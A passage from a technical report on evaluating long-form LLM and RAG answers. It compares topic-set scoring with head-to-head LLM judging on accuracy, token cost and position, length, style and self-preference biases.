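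| Enrolment fell by a third | Yes | No |
| The council sold the site for housing | Yes | No |
| The sale paid for a playground | Yes | No |
| Residents petitioned to save the pool | No | Yes |
| The swimming club disbanded | No | Yes |
| The council ran a bus to the school's pool | No | Yes |
| Six lifeguards lost their jobs | No | Yes |

The concise answer states eight topics, six of which match. The padded answer states twelve, seven of which match.

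| | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6/8 = 0.75 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Recall | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The padded answer has higher recall, but the concise answer has a higher F1 score. Recall is the better measure if the main concern is that readers might miss something, while F1 also accounts for how much else they have to read.

The lead on F1 would disappear if the judge had combined two of the padded answer's five unmatched topics into one. That answer's precision would then be 7/11, and the two answers would tie at an F1 of 0.67. Precision also treats every unmatched topic alike, so a true and useful point that the reference omits lowers the score as much as an irrelevant one.

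Suppose the unsupported list has two entries, "the council plans a new pool" and "an accident caused the closure", and the padded answer states the first. The padded answer scores 1/2 at the topic level and 1 at the response level, while the concise answer scores 0 on both. Unlike precision, these scores distinguish a false claim from harmless padding.

The same reversal occurs in ASTRA-QA's results. When each system searched only the documents relevant to a question, ArchRAG had higher recall than GraphRAG's local search mode (57.9% vs. 53.8%) but lower precision (62.4% vs. 73.3%) and a lower F1 (55.2% vs. 57.8%). An evaluator should therefore choose the main score before seeing the results and report precision and recall alongside it.

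### Matching in stages

Shared words are no safer a guide when matching topics than they are in ROUGE-L. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, split the task into stages. The method first divides the reference and the answer into self-contained facts of similar size, replacing pronouns with names where necessary. It then takes each reference fact in turn:

1. A word-based filter finds facts in the answer with similar wording.
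2. A language model checks whether any of these candidates entails the reference fact, meaning that the reference fact must be true if the candidate is.
3. If none does, a second filter looks for facts with a similar meaning, using embeddings (numerical representations of text).
4. The model checks the new candidates. If it still finds no match, the reference fact counts as missing.

When there are several candidates, the model can pick the best one or combine several that cover the reference fact only together.

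In the earlier example, "enrolment fell by a third", the false version with "rose" would probably pass the word-based filter, but the model should reject it. The true paraphrase, "one pupil in three stopped coming", would fail the word-based filter, but the second filter should find it and the model should accept it.

Ardestani and colleagues compared this staged method with a single prompt that listed all the reference facts and all the facts in the answer, using Gemini 1.5 Flash for both. On questions whose answers are lists of names with supporting evidence, the staged method had an F1 score of 0.86 and the single prompt 0.52. These scores measure the accuracy of the matching decisions, not the quality of the answers. A common error with the single prompt was matching a reference fact to itself instead of to a fact in the answer.

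The scores were only 0.53 and 0.42 on paragraph-length answers to experts' questions, which are closer to the long answers this report covers. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, supplied the correct labels in these tests, but it had agreed closely with people on a smaller sample.

A cheaper way to improve matching is to show the judge some graded examples. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a model check students' chemistry answers against a list of criteria. Five examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 decisions. The examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 others wrong, so it is worth testing them first on a sample with human labels.

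### How large a topic should be

The size of a topic affects what the judge checks and how much each point counts. ASTRA-QA often uses bare terms such as "Cloze Prompting (CP)", a way of putting questions to a language model. An answer could mention the term, describe it wrongly and still get credit. AutoNuggetizer's nuggets are short statements, so the judge has a claim to check. The prompt in *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) specifies full sentences of about 10 to 20 words, including the time or place where necessary. These sentences are more precise, but an answer is more likely to match only part of one.

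Splitting a topic gives it more weight. Suppose the person who wrote the Eastmere list had treated the sale of the site and the building of houses there as separate topics. The concise answer covers both and the padded answer covers neither, so each would cover 7 of 11 topics, and the padded answer would lose its lead on recall.

Duplicates have the same effect. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces duplication by writing each nugget as a question with one or more acceptable answers. "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" become one nugget, which accepts either 305 feet or 93 metres. The system finds duplicates by comparing embeddings of the questions and asking a language model to confirm the likely matches. It then keeps the 20 most important nuggets for each topic.

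A topic can also be so general that every competent system covers it, or so specific that none does. Either way, it doesn't help separate the systems, because it adds the same amount to every score. The tool that Dietz describes shows the author which existing answers match a nugget, so that the author can reword it before adding it to the list.

Dietz and colleagues look for useful distinctions automatically. A judge compares pairs of answers head to head, and a model then writes questions that the winner answers much better than the loser. Each pair adds at most one question to the list, up to a total of 20. This makes the list better at separating strong systems, but any bias in the head-to-head judge can carry over into it. Lists made this way gave worse rankings when they had fewer than 20 questions. Across the methods tested, the best lists had 15 or 20 questions on most datasets.

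Some topics are harder to check than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge the same research reports on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions averaging 14.3 criteria each. The models disagreed on 14–15% of criteria requiring a list of items or depth, but on 28% of those requiring critical analysis. Topics such as "explains the limitations well" are therefore likely to produce noisier scores than "states that enrolment fell by a third".

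### Weights and partial credit

Equal weights imply that the lifeguards' jobs matter as much as the reason the pool closed. ResearcherBench instead gives each criterion a weight from 1, for something nice to have, to 3, for a core finding. The tool that Rao and Callison-Burch built also allows negative weights for content that an answer should avoid:

score = (weights of the criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive weights)

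Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1.

Suppose the leak, the repair cost and the sale of the site each have a weight of 3, and the other seven Eastmere topics each have a weight of 1. The concise answer earns 12 of the 16 possible points and scores 0.75, while the padded answer earns 11 and scores 0.69. This reverses the ranking from unweighted recall. If the false claim about a new pool has a weight of −2, the padded answer drops to 9/16, or 0.56.

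These weights are reasonable, but so are others that would favour the padded answer. Anyone who uses weights should set them before scoring and also report the unweighted result, so that readers can see whether the weights change the ranking.

Partial credit raises a similar problem. Suppose the padded answer covers two of its seven topics only partly, saying that lessons moved "elsewhere" and that "some staff" lost their jobs. Its recall is 0.50 if partial matches earn nothing, 0.60 if they earn half a point and 0.70 if they earn a full point. The concise answer scores 0.60, so the padded answer could lose, tie or win depending on the rule for partial credit.

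People and models also disagree about what counts as partial. On the same nuggets in the TREC evaluation, NIST assessors chose "partially supported" for 4–7% of verdicts and GPT-4o for 18–19%. Under a strict rule, many answers therefore lost credit that a person would have given them. Ardestani and colleagues saw a similar pattern. In one case, an answer described a town's location correctly but left out the county, and people accepted it as a match while the models did not.

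A strict scoring rule is also risky when the list is short, because each verdict changes the score a lot. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that counting only fully supported vital nuggets was too strict for their data, so they used a score that counts all nuggets and gives credit for partial support.

A better-written list can remove some of these borderline cases. Li and colleagues label each nugget that has several acceptable answers as OR if any one is enough, or as AND if all are required. An AND label on "Why did the pool close?" would require both the leak and the cost of repairs. The evaluator could also split such a nugget in two, which gives credit for each half but doubles the nugget's total weight.

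### One call or many

A judge can check the whole list in one call, in batches, or with a separate call for each topic. For 17 topics, ASTRA-QA's method needs one call per answer, AutoNuggetizer's batches of ten need two, and separate calls need 17. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend separate calls because when a judge is given all the criteria together, its verdict on one may influence its verdicts on the others.

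In a later paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the same researchers (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how much this matters by running three inexpensive LLM judges both ways on chatbot replies, essays and other texts. On a sample of 106 texts, the two methods gave the same verdict in 77%, 88% and 77% of cases, depending on the judge. Two runs of the single-call version agreed more often, in 86%, 93% and 88% of cases, so ordinary variation explains some of the disagreement between the methods, but the choice of method clearly had an effect too.

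It is less clear that separate calls are more accurate. One judge's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points on one dataset when it checked all the criteria together, but the drop was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Many of the verdicts were ratings on a scale, which shift more easily than decisions about whether a topic is present. On the chemistry answers, where each criterion is either met or not, the two methods agreed in 86–93% of cases. But most of the texts were much shorter than a research report, where a judge has more chances to overlook something.

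Checking every topic in a single call is a reasonable default for a short list of concrete topics. The evaluator can run a sample both ways and switch to separate calls or small batches if the verdicts differ by more than they do between two identical runs. Separate calls only show which reference topics an answer covers, so they give recall but not precision. To calculate precision or F1, the evaluator needs another call that lists everything else the answer says.

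## What each protocol costs in calls, tokens and time

Judging many systems head to head takes many calls to the judge, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Each call is also long, because it includes two answers. Scoring answers against a reference topic set takes fewer and shorter calls, but someone has to build the topic sets first.

### Counting the calls

Suppose *n* systems each answer the same question. They form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and an order swap doubles the number of calls. The calls per question are therefore:

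round robin in both orders = *n*(*n* − 1)

fixed baseline in both orders = 2(*n* − 1)

reference-based scoring = *n*

The second formula applies when the baseline is one of the *n* systems. With an outside baseline, such as the human-written answers in RAG-QA Arena, the formula becomes 2*n*. The third formula applies when the judge checks the whole topic set in one call.

| Systems | Round robin | Fixed baseline | Reference-based scoring |
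|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 11 | 110 | 20 | 11 |
| 20 | 380 | 38 | 20 |

Showing each pair in only one order, chosen at random, halves the number of calls in the first two columns. The evaluator can also compare each answer with only a few opponents. Dietz and colleagues used four opponents per answer, which takes 4*n* calls per question, so the number of calls grows linearly with the number of systems.

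Adding a twelfth system later takes 22 more calls per question in a round robin, two with a fixed baseline and one with a topic set.

These counts also assume that one call covers every criterion. The head-to-head prompt in ASTRA-QA does this by having the judge pick winners on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment, then an overall winner. Edge and colleagues judged their four criteria separately and ran each comparison five times, for a total of 20 calls per pair of answers.

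### ASTRA-QA's measurement

Wang and colleagues measured the cost of both protocols on 200 randomly chosen questions, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Protocol | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Head to head, both orders | 36,623,666 | 154,784 seconds (43 hours) |
| Head to head, one order | About 18.3 million | About 76,000 seconds (21 hours) |
| Reference-based scoring | 1,687,701 | 7,474 seconds (2 hours) |

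Compared with head-to-head judging in both orders, reference-based scoring used 21.7 times fewer tokens and took 20.7 times less time.

The paper does not report how many systems these totals cover. It gives win rates for every pair of the eleven systems tested, but its main comparison of the two protocols includes only five. If the totals cover all eleven, head-to-head judging took 200 × 110 = 22,000 calls at about 1,665 tokens each, and reference-based scoring took 200 × 11 = 2,200 calls at about 767 tokens each. On that assumption, the 21.7-fold token saving comes from making ten times fewer calls and using 2.2 times fewer tokens per call.

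If the totals covered only five systems, a head-to-head call would have used about 9,160 tokens and a reference-based call about 1,690. Adding one more answer to the prompt probably wouldn't make a call more than five times as long, so the totals more plausibly cover eleven systems. The calculations below assume that they do.

A ratio of 2.2 is consistent with the differences between the two prompts. The head-to-head prompt contains two answers, and the judge has to explain four verdicts. The reference-based prompt contains one answer and a list of 17 short topics on average, and the judge returns only a list of topics.

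On the same assumption, a head-to-head call took about 7.0 seconds and a reference-based call about 3.4, which suggests that the calls ran mostly one after another. No call depends on another's result, so an evaluator could run many at once and finish much sooner, but would still use as many tokens. The token counts are therefore a better guide than these times to what another evaluation would cost.

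### How the saving depends on the design

The 21.7-fold saving applies to a round robin of eleven systems in both orders. With the same tokens per call, the saving for *n* systems is:

saving over a round robin = 2.17 × (*n* − 1)

saving over a fixed baseline = 2.17 × 2(*n* − 1) / *n*

For eleven systems, the saving over comparison with a fixed baseline in both orders is 3.9-fold. It cannot exceed 4.3-fold for any number of systems, because the number of calls grows linearly under both protocols.

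With only two systems, a round robin and a fixed baseline involve the same comparisons, and head-to-head judging uses 2.2 times as many tokens as reference-based scoring. Most of this gap comes from judging each pair twice, once in each order. If the judge sees each pair only once, in random order, head-to-head judging uses about 1,665 tokens per question and reference-based scoring about 1,534.

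### From tokens to money

At $1 per million tokens, evaluating the 200 questions head to head would cost $36.62, and reference-based scoring would cost $1.69.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from OpenAI's page for its cost analysis. GPT-4o cost $1.25 per million input tokens through the batch service, so the two evaluations would cost $45.78 and $2.11. With GPT-4-turbo, at $5 per million, they would cost $183 and $8.44.

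These prices date from the period of the study, which appeared in January 2025, so they illustrate the calculation and should not go into a budget. They also cover only input. Gao and colleagues could ignore output because their judge returned only a number or a short label, but ASTRA-QA's judge writes explanations, and output tokens usually cost more. For a current estimate, the evaluator should run a small sample, record input and output separately, and apply the two prices on the provider's page:

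cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

An open-weight judge can be much cheaper for someone who already has the hardware. Gao and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 70B on four H100 GPUs uses $0.05 of electricity per million tokens, or $1.83 for the whole head-to-head evaluation. The estimate excludes the cost of buying and maintaining the GPUs.

With two systems, reference-based scoring uses about 359,000 fewer tokens than head-to-head judging over all 200 questions, a saving of 36 cents at $1 per million tokens. At that scale, the cost of judging is no reason to prefer either protocol.

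### The cost of building the topic sets

ASTRA-QA leaves the calls, tokens and time needed to build the topic sets out of its comparison and doesn't report them elsewhere. GPT-4o drafts and refines the topics, then checks whether each question depends on documents outside its evidence. Wang and colleagues retrieve ten related documents per question for that check.

The source documents contain about 16.1 million tokens for 869 questions, so reading each document once would take about 18,500 tokens per question. The full pipeline probably uses more, since several steps involve documents.

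Let *B* be the number of tokens needed to build the topic set for one question, *h* the tokens per head-to-head call and *r* the tokens per reference-based call. Reference-based scoring is cheaper than a round robin in both orders if

*B* < *n*(*n* − 1)*h* − *nr*

and cheaper than a fixed baseline in both orders if

*B* < 2(*n* − 1)*h* − *nr*

The number of questions does not appear in either formula because every question needs its own topic set. The table shows the most tokens a topic set can use before it stops saving tokens overall, with *h* = 1,665 and *r* = 767.

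| Systems | Break-even cost against a round robin | Break-even cost against a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| 5 | 29,500 tokens | 9,500 tokens |
| 11 | 174,700 tokens | 24,900 tokens |
| 20 | 617,400 tokens | 47,900 tokens |

If a topic set takes 18,500 tokens to build, the tokens it saves in judging offset that with five systems when the alternative is a round robin, and with nine when the alternative is a fixed baseline. If it takes 100,000 tokens, those numbers rise to nine and 41 systems.

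The systems can be developed at different times. If a team compares each new version of its system with the same old version, judging the pair in both orders takes about 3,330 tokens per question, while scoring the new version against a topic set takes 767. If the topic set took 18,500 tokens to create, using it takes fewer tokens in total by the eighth new version. A team that expects to run only one comparison is unlikely to save tokens by creating a topic set.

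Dietz and colleagues report prompt counts for one experiment, which covered 51 systems and 22 questions from TREC 2025. Building the nugget set took 4,384 prompts to compare answers head to head and 747 to write nuggets from the results. Grading the answers took another 21,474 prompts because the judge checked each nugget in a separate call. Building therefore accounted for 19% of the total. If the judge had checked all the nuggets for an answer in one call, grading would have taken about 1,100 prompts, and building would have accounted for over 80% of the total.

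At this scale, having people edit the topic sets costs more than it saves on judging. NIST assessors spent an hour per question editing GPT-4o's drafts, so 200 questions would take 200 hours. Avoiding a round robin of eleven systems on those questions would save about $35 in tokens, at $1 per million. The editing can still be worth paying for if it makes the topic sets better.

### What raises the bill

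Longer reports increase the number of tokens in each call. The outputs in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues average over 9,000 tokens, so 10,000 is a realistic length for a research report. The table covers eleven systems and 200 questions, and counts only the tokens in the reports.

| Protocol | Calls | Report tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin, both orders | 22,000 | 440 million |
| Fixed baseline, both orders | 4,000 | 80 million |
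| Reference-based, one call per report | 2,200 | 22 million |
| Reference-based, two calls per report | 4,400 | 44 million |
| Reference-based, 17 calls per report | 37,400 | 374 million |

In the last row, the judge checks each of 17 topics in a separate call. Every call has to include the whole report again, which removes most of the saving over a round robin and makes the evaluation nearly five times as expensive as using a fixed baseline. Checking the topics in two batches keeps most of the saving.

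When the instructions and topic list are short compared with the reports, reference-based scoring uses fewer tokens than a round robin in both orders only if the judge makes fewer than 2(*n* − 1) calls per report, where *n* is the number of systems. At 17 calls per report, this requires at least ten systems. With four or more calls per report, reference-based scoring always uses more tokens than comparing each system with a fixed baseline in both orders.

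Checking the cited sources as well as the answers can take far more prompts. Dietz and colleagues split the cited documents into paragraphs and graded each paragraph against the nuggets, which took 855,235 prompts, about 40 times as many as grading the answers. A version that combined the grades for answers and cited documents would have reduced this to 160,316. The paper's experiments cost $700 in total using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and a single experiment on the TREC data took about 24 hours.

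Using several judges and repeating their judgments multiplies the number of calls. Hossain and Sarıyüce had five judges assess each pair of answers three times, which takes 15 calls per question, or 1,875 calls to compare two methods on 125 questions. Each answer was 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. If they averaged 1,500, the answers alone would take up about 5.6 million tokens for each pair of methods. Repeating every call with the answers in reverse order would have doubled the calls and tokens.

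Repetition multiplies the tokens both protocols use by the same factor, but the topic sets only have to be built once. With 15 runs of every call, reference-based scoring saves about 26,900 tokens per question even with two systems. Building the topic set took 18,500 tokens in the earlier example, so a single evaluation would save more tokens than that.

In *Deep Research*, a survey of systems that write research reports, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that large-scale pairwise judging is especially expensive for long outputs. They suggest reducing the cost with open-source judges and with algorithms that select the most informative comparisons. The tournament that Xu and colleagues tested is one such algorithm.

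### More questions or more comparisons

An evaluator with a fixed budget must either compare many systems on a few questions or make fewer comparisons on many questions. Gao and colleagues tested this trade-off with 18 models and two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval and 500 harder user requests from Arena Hard. They measured how closely each resulting ranking matched the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

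Arena Hard has 500 questions, with 18 answers to each in this test. Scoring every answer once takes 9,000 calls, while a full round robin, which compares every pair of answers in both orders, takes 500 × 18 × 17 = 153,000. The researchers therefore gave the head-to-head judge the same number of calls as pointwise scoring and varied how they distributed those calls across questions. With 9,000 calls, for example, the judge could run a full round robin on only 29 questions or make 18 comparisons on each of the 500.

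The researchers drew 1,000 random samples for each way of dividing the budget. With fewer questions and more comparisons per question, the average correlation with the human ranking declined, as did the lower end of its confidence interval. They recommend adding questions before adding comparisons per question.

Comparing each model only with a fixed baseline, an older version of GPT-4, instead of with every other model reduces the comparisons per question from 306 to 34. On Arena Hard, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, this lowered the correlation with the human ranking from 0.94 to 0.93. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

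Whether comparisons were worth the extra calls also depended on the judge. When GPT-4o scored each Arena Hard answer from 0 to 9, the average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking, slightly above the 0.94 from a round robin with 17 times as many calls. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the correlation was 0.93 for the round robin and only 0.69 for scoring. Some open-weight judges still did better when comparing answers head to head, even when both methods used the same number of calls.

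This evidence is limited for long answers because the judges and models are from 2024 or earlier, the prompts are general requests, and the pointwise judge had no reference. The study supports spreading comparisons over more questions, but it does not compare head-to-head judging with topic sets at equal cost.

Topic sets also make additional questions more expensive. Using the token counts from ASTRA-QA and eleven systems, a budget of 10 million tokens would cover:

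- 54 questions with a round robin in both orders
- 300 questions with a fixed baseline in both orders
- 1,185 questions with topic sets that already exist
- 371 questions if each topic set costs 18,500 tokens to build.

An existing benchmark with topic sets therefore gives by far the most questions for the money. If the evaluator has to build the sets, the advantage over a fixed baseline is small, and it disappears if building each set takes more than about 24,900 tokens. Under every protocol, each extra question needs a new answer from all eleven systems. If those answers are expensive to produce, as they can be for research reports, their cost may limit the number of questions more than the cost of judging does.

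## Order, length and style biases in head-to-head judging

A head-to-head judge can favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, its length, its tone or the model that wrote it. These biases can be as large as the differences papers report between systems, and adding questions doesn't remove them.

### Comparing a system with itself

In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Yan and colleagues compared LightRAG with itself. LightRAG is a RAG system that searches a graph of entities and the relations between them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the answers shown first did better, and the win rates could differ by more than 30 percentage points, which is a wider gap than 65% against 35% if there are no ties.

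After correcting for order, the researchers looked at how the result varied with length. The answers averaged about 200 tokens, and a difference of only 25 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 points in favour of the longer answers, or at least 75% to 25% if there were no ties.

Length and order biases had both helped LightRAG in earlier comparisons with plain RAG, because it tends to write longer answers and the usual procedure always put its answers first. LightRAG beat plain RAG by 72% to 28% under that procedure. With the corrected procedure, plain RAG came out slightly ahead, and most of the other gaps between the systems tested were also small.

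Order and length may not explain the whole reversal, because Zeng and colleagues also wrote new questions, had the judge score each answer instead of just picking a winner, replaced diversity with relevance as a criterion, and allowed ties. On a set of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's developers had reported a 66.7% win rate over plain RAG, and the corrected figure was 39.1%. Some of that drop comes from the ties, which made up over 20% of the results in most comparisons. Changing only the order, while keeping the original questions and prompt, would have shown how much of the lead came from order.

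### Which position the judge favours

Newer judges have position bias too. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare two of LightRAG's retrieval modes, called low and high, on 200 questions. The low mode won 33% of comparisons when its answers came first and 47% when they came second. It lost in both orders, with a balanced win rate of 40%. Answers did better in second position, the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues found.

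Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used three measures to study position bias:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the same prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.
- Preference fairness shows which position benefits. It runs from −1, if the first answer always wins, to 1, if the second always wins.

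Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders without ties. The same answer wins both times in 70 pairs, the answer shown first wins both times in 24, and the answer shown second wins both times in 6, so position consistency is 0.70. For two answers, preference fairness simplifies to the share of pairs in which the second position wins both times minus the share in which the first does, or 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18. This is the order effect from the earlier worked example with the sign reversed. For the two LightRAG modes, preference fairness is 0.47 − 0.33 = 0.14.

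The study tested 15 judges, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Judge | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
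| | DevBench | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| | DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| | DevBench | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MT-Bench | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Judges are highly consistent when a prompt is repeated exactly, so most of the inconsistency between orders is not random. GPT-4o nearly always repeated its verdict on an identical prompt, but changed it in about a quarter of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same pattern in a newer judge, Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest repeatability in the study (0.992) but was also among the most position-biased. A paper that reports only that its judge gives the same results when rerun has therefore not ruled out position bias.

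Like Brocai and Becker, Shi and colleagues conclude that a judge's consistency depends strongly on the quality gap between the two answers. Consistency also varied with the judge and the task, but prompt length had little effect.

The finding about quality is plausible, but the way the paper measures the quality gap exaggerates the effect. The paper defines the gap as the distance between a system's win rate and 50%, and calculates the win rate from the same judge's verdicts, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win. A judge that is inconsistent on every pair therefore produces a win rate of 50% and a gap of zero, however different the answers are. In general, the gap cannot be larger than half the position consistency, so the calculation itself creates some of the relationship between them.

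*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, the winner changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. These pairs were barely more alike than the others by embedding similarity, a measure that doesn't depend on the judge, with an average of 0.876 against 0.868. But two summaries can be similar in meaning and differ in quality, and nearly all the pairs in this study were close paraphrases.

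The layout of the prompt had a clearer effect. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article below the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the second summary in both layouts. But it favoured the first answer in the LightRAG experiment and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where the first answer won a majority of repeated votes on 21 of 29 questions. An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's position bias with the prompt and kind of answers that the evaluation will use, rather than look up a figure and subtract it.

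### Length or content

The judge also tended to choose the longer summary. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner, although winners were only about 14 words longer than losers on average. Zarei and colleagues then had the models revise every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. After this revision, the longer summary won 57% of pairs, and the average difference in length between winners and losers was about one word.

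The judges may have been right to prefer the longer drafts, because the revisions could have changed the content as well as the length. Fourteen words are enough to add a fact. The study has no human ratings to compare with the judges' preferences.

A judge that prefers the padded Eastmere answer because it sets the scene at greater length has a length bias. But if the concise answer gained a sentence about the residents' petition and then won more often, the extra wins would be deserved. The longer answer does better in both cases, so a correlation between length and winning isn't enough to tell bias from good judgment.

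A better test of length bias adds words without adding information. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with repetitive lists. Every judge they tested was affected to some degree, though GPT-4 was affected much less than the others. Zeng and colleagues observed that adding meaningless tokens to an answer could improve its chances of winning.

### Whether comparison makes style matter more

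An answer's length and tone could also bias a pointwise judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing two answers makes these biases worse. They had four judges from the Llama and Qwen families compare MT-Bench responses. For each response that a judge rejected, another model then wrote three versions with the same facts. One was more assertive, one used denser and more elaborate language, and one was more polite and accommodating. The table shows how often these rewrites changed the judge's preference.

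| Change to the rejected response | Head-to-head judging | Pointwise scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More polite and accommodating | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The head-to-head judges saw every pair in both orders, so position bias alone doesn't explain the difference. But a flip could correct a wrong first verdict, so it isn't necessarily an error. The flip rates also include any changes that a neutral rewrite would have caused.

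Part of the difference comes from how each protocol handles similar answers. In a second experiment, judges assessed only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair followed all of them. Pointwise judges gave the two responses the same score in 85–93% of cases, while head-to-head judges declared a tie in only 2–7%. Head-to-head judges therefore nearly always picked a winner, even though the responses were equally good on the stated criterion.

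A judge's willingness to pick a winner is useful when the difference between two answers is real, as it usually was in the pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally. A judge that often gives equal scores is less likely to reward a confident tone, but it can also miss a real improvement.

Pointwise scoring could detect differences in quality, so its advantage did not come only from a lack of sensitivity. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke at least one, and both protocols usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, head-to-head judging became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of pointwise scoring barely changed.

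This is good evidence that comparison can make superficial features matter more, at least for these judges. It is weaker evidence for reports of several pages, where the differences in content are larger. The pointwise judges also had no reference, so the 9% flip rate can't be used as an estimate for scoring against a topic set.

### Judges that favour their own text

A judge may also prefer answers from its own model or model family. Zheng and colleagues looked for this bias in 2023 but had too little data to tell whether it exists. The bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may have written the best ones.

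Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and the preference appeared both with and without a scoring rubric. The study shows that self-preference still affects recent models, although its judges ranked eight answers at once rather than comparing two.

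A judge's bias toward its own answers can extend to answers from other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight judges compare answers from four model families, with no judge assessing its own answers. They averaged each judge's verdicts over both answer orders, counting disagreements as ties. Answers from a judge's own family scored 6.7 percentage points higher with that judge than with the other judges.

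Their results also show that the Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own family by 7.6 points relative to the other judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, against an average of 54.4% from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, against 42.1%. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would be misleading, because all the judges rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. On that measure only the Qwen judge looks biased, since it gave Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers about the same as everyone else's.

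Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was more predictable to the judge, and adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

Another explanation is that a model that answers a question badly may also judge it badly. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model, and checked whether the judge's preference changed. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers an average 37.6% probability of being better, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Only about half of the results from the four earlier studies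 they reproduced remained statistically significant.

Much of what earlier work called self-preference is therefore probably ordinary error. For someone comparing systems, the cause matters less than the effect on the ranking, because a judge that repeats its own mistake when grading will still give too much credit to an answer containing that mistake.

### What the remedies fix

Judging each pair in both orders cancels the average advantage of a position, but it does not show which answer the judge would have preferred without the bias. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, each system gets half a win, even if one answer is much better.

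In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Rates above 50% require a systematic preference for a position. If a judge picked a particular answer with the same probability *p* in either order, its two independent verdicts would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%.

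Suppose system A has the better answer to 70% of the questions. If the judge decides 55% of pairs by position and gets the rest right, A's win rate averaged over both orders is 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 50% = 59%. A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 18. Swapping the order also doesn't correct for length, tone or self-preference biases, because they favor the same answer in either position.

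Allowing ties doesn't reliably reduce position bias. In the study of news summaries, a tie option alone increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, counting both changes of winner and ties declared in only one order. In a two-step method, the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries on each criterion and then compared them, with ties allowed. This reduced disagreement by 44–65% compared with judging each criterion without the analysis or the tie option.

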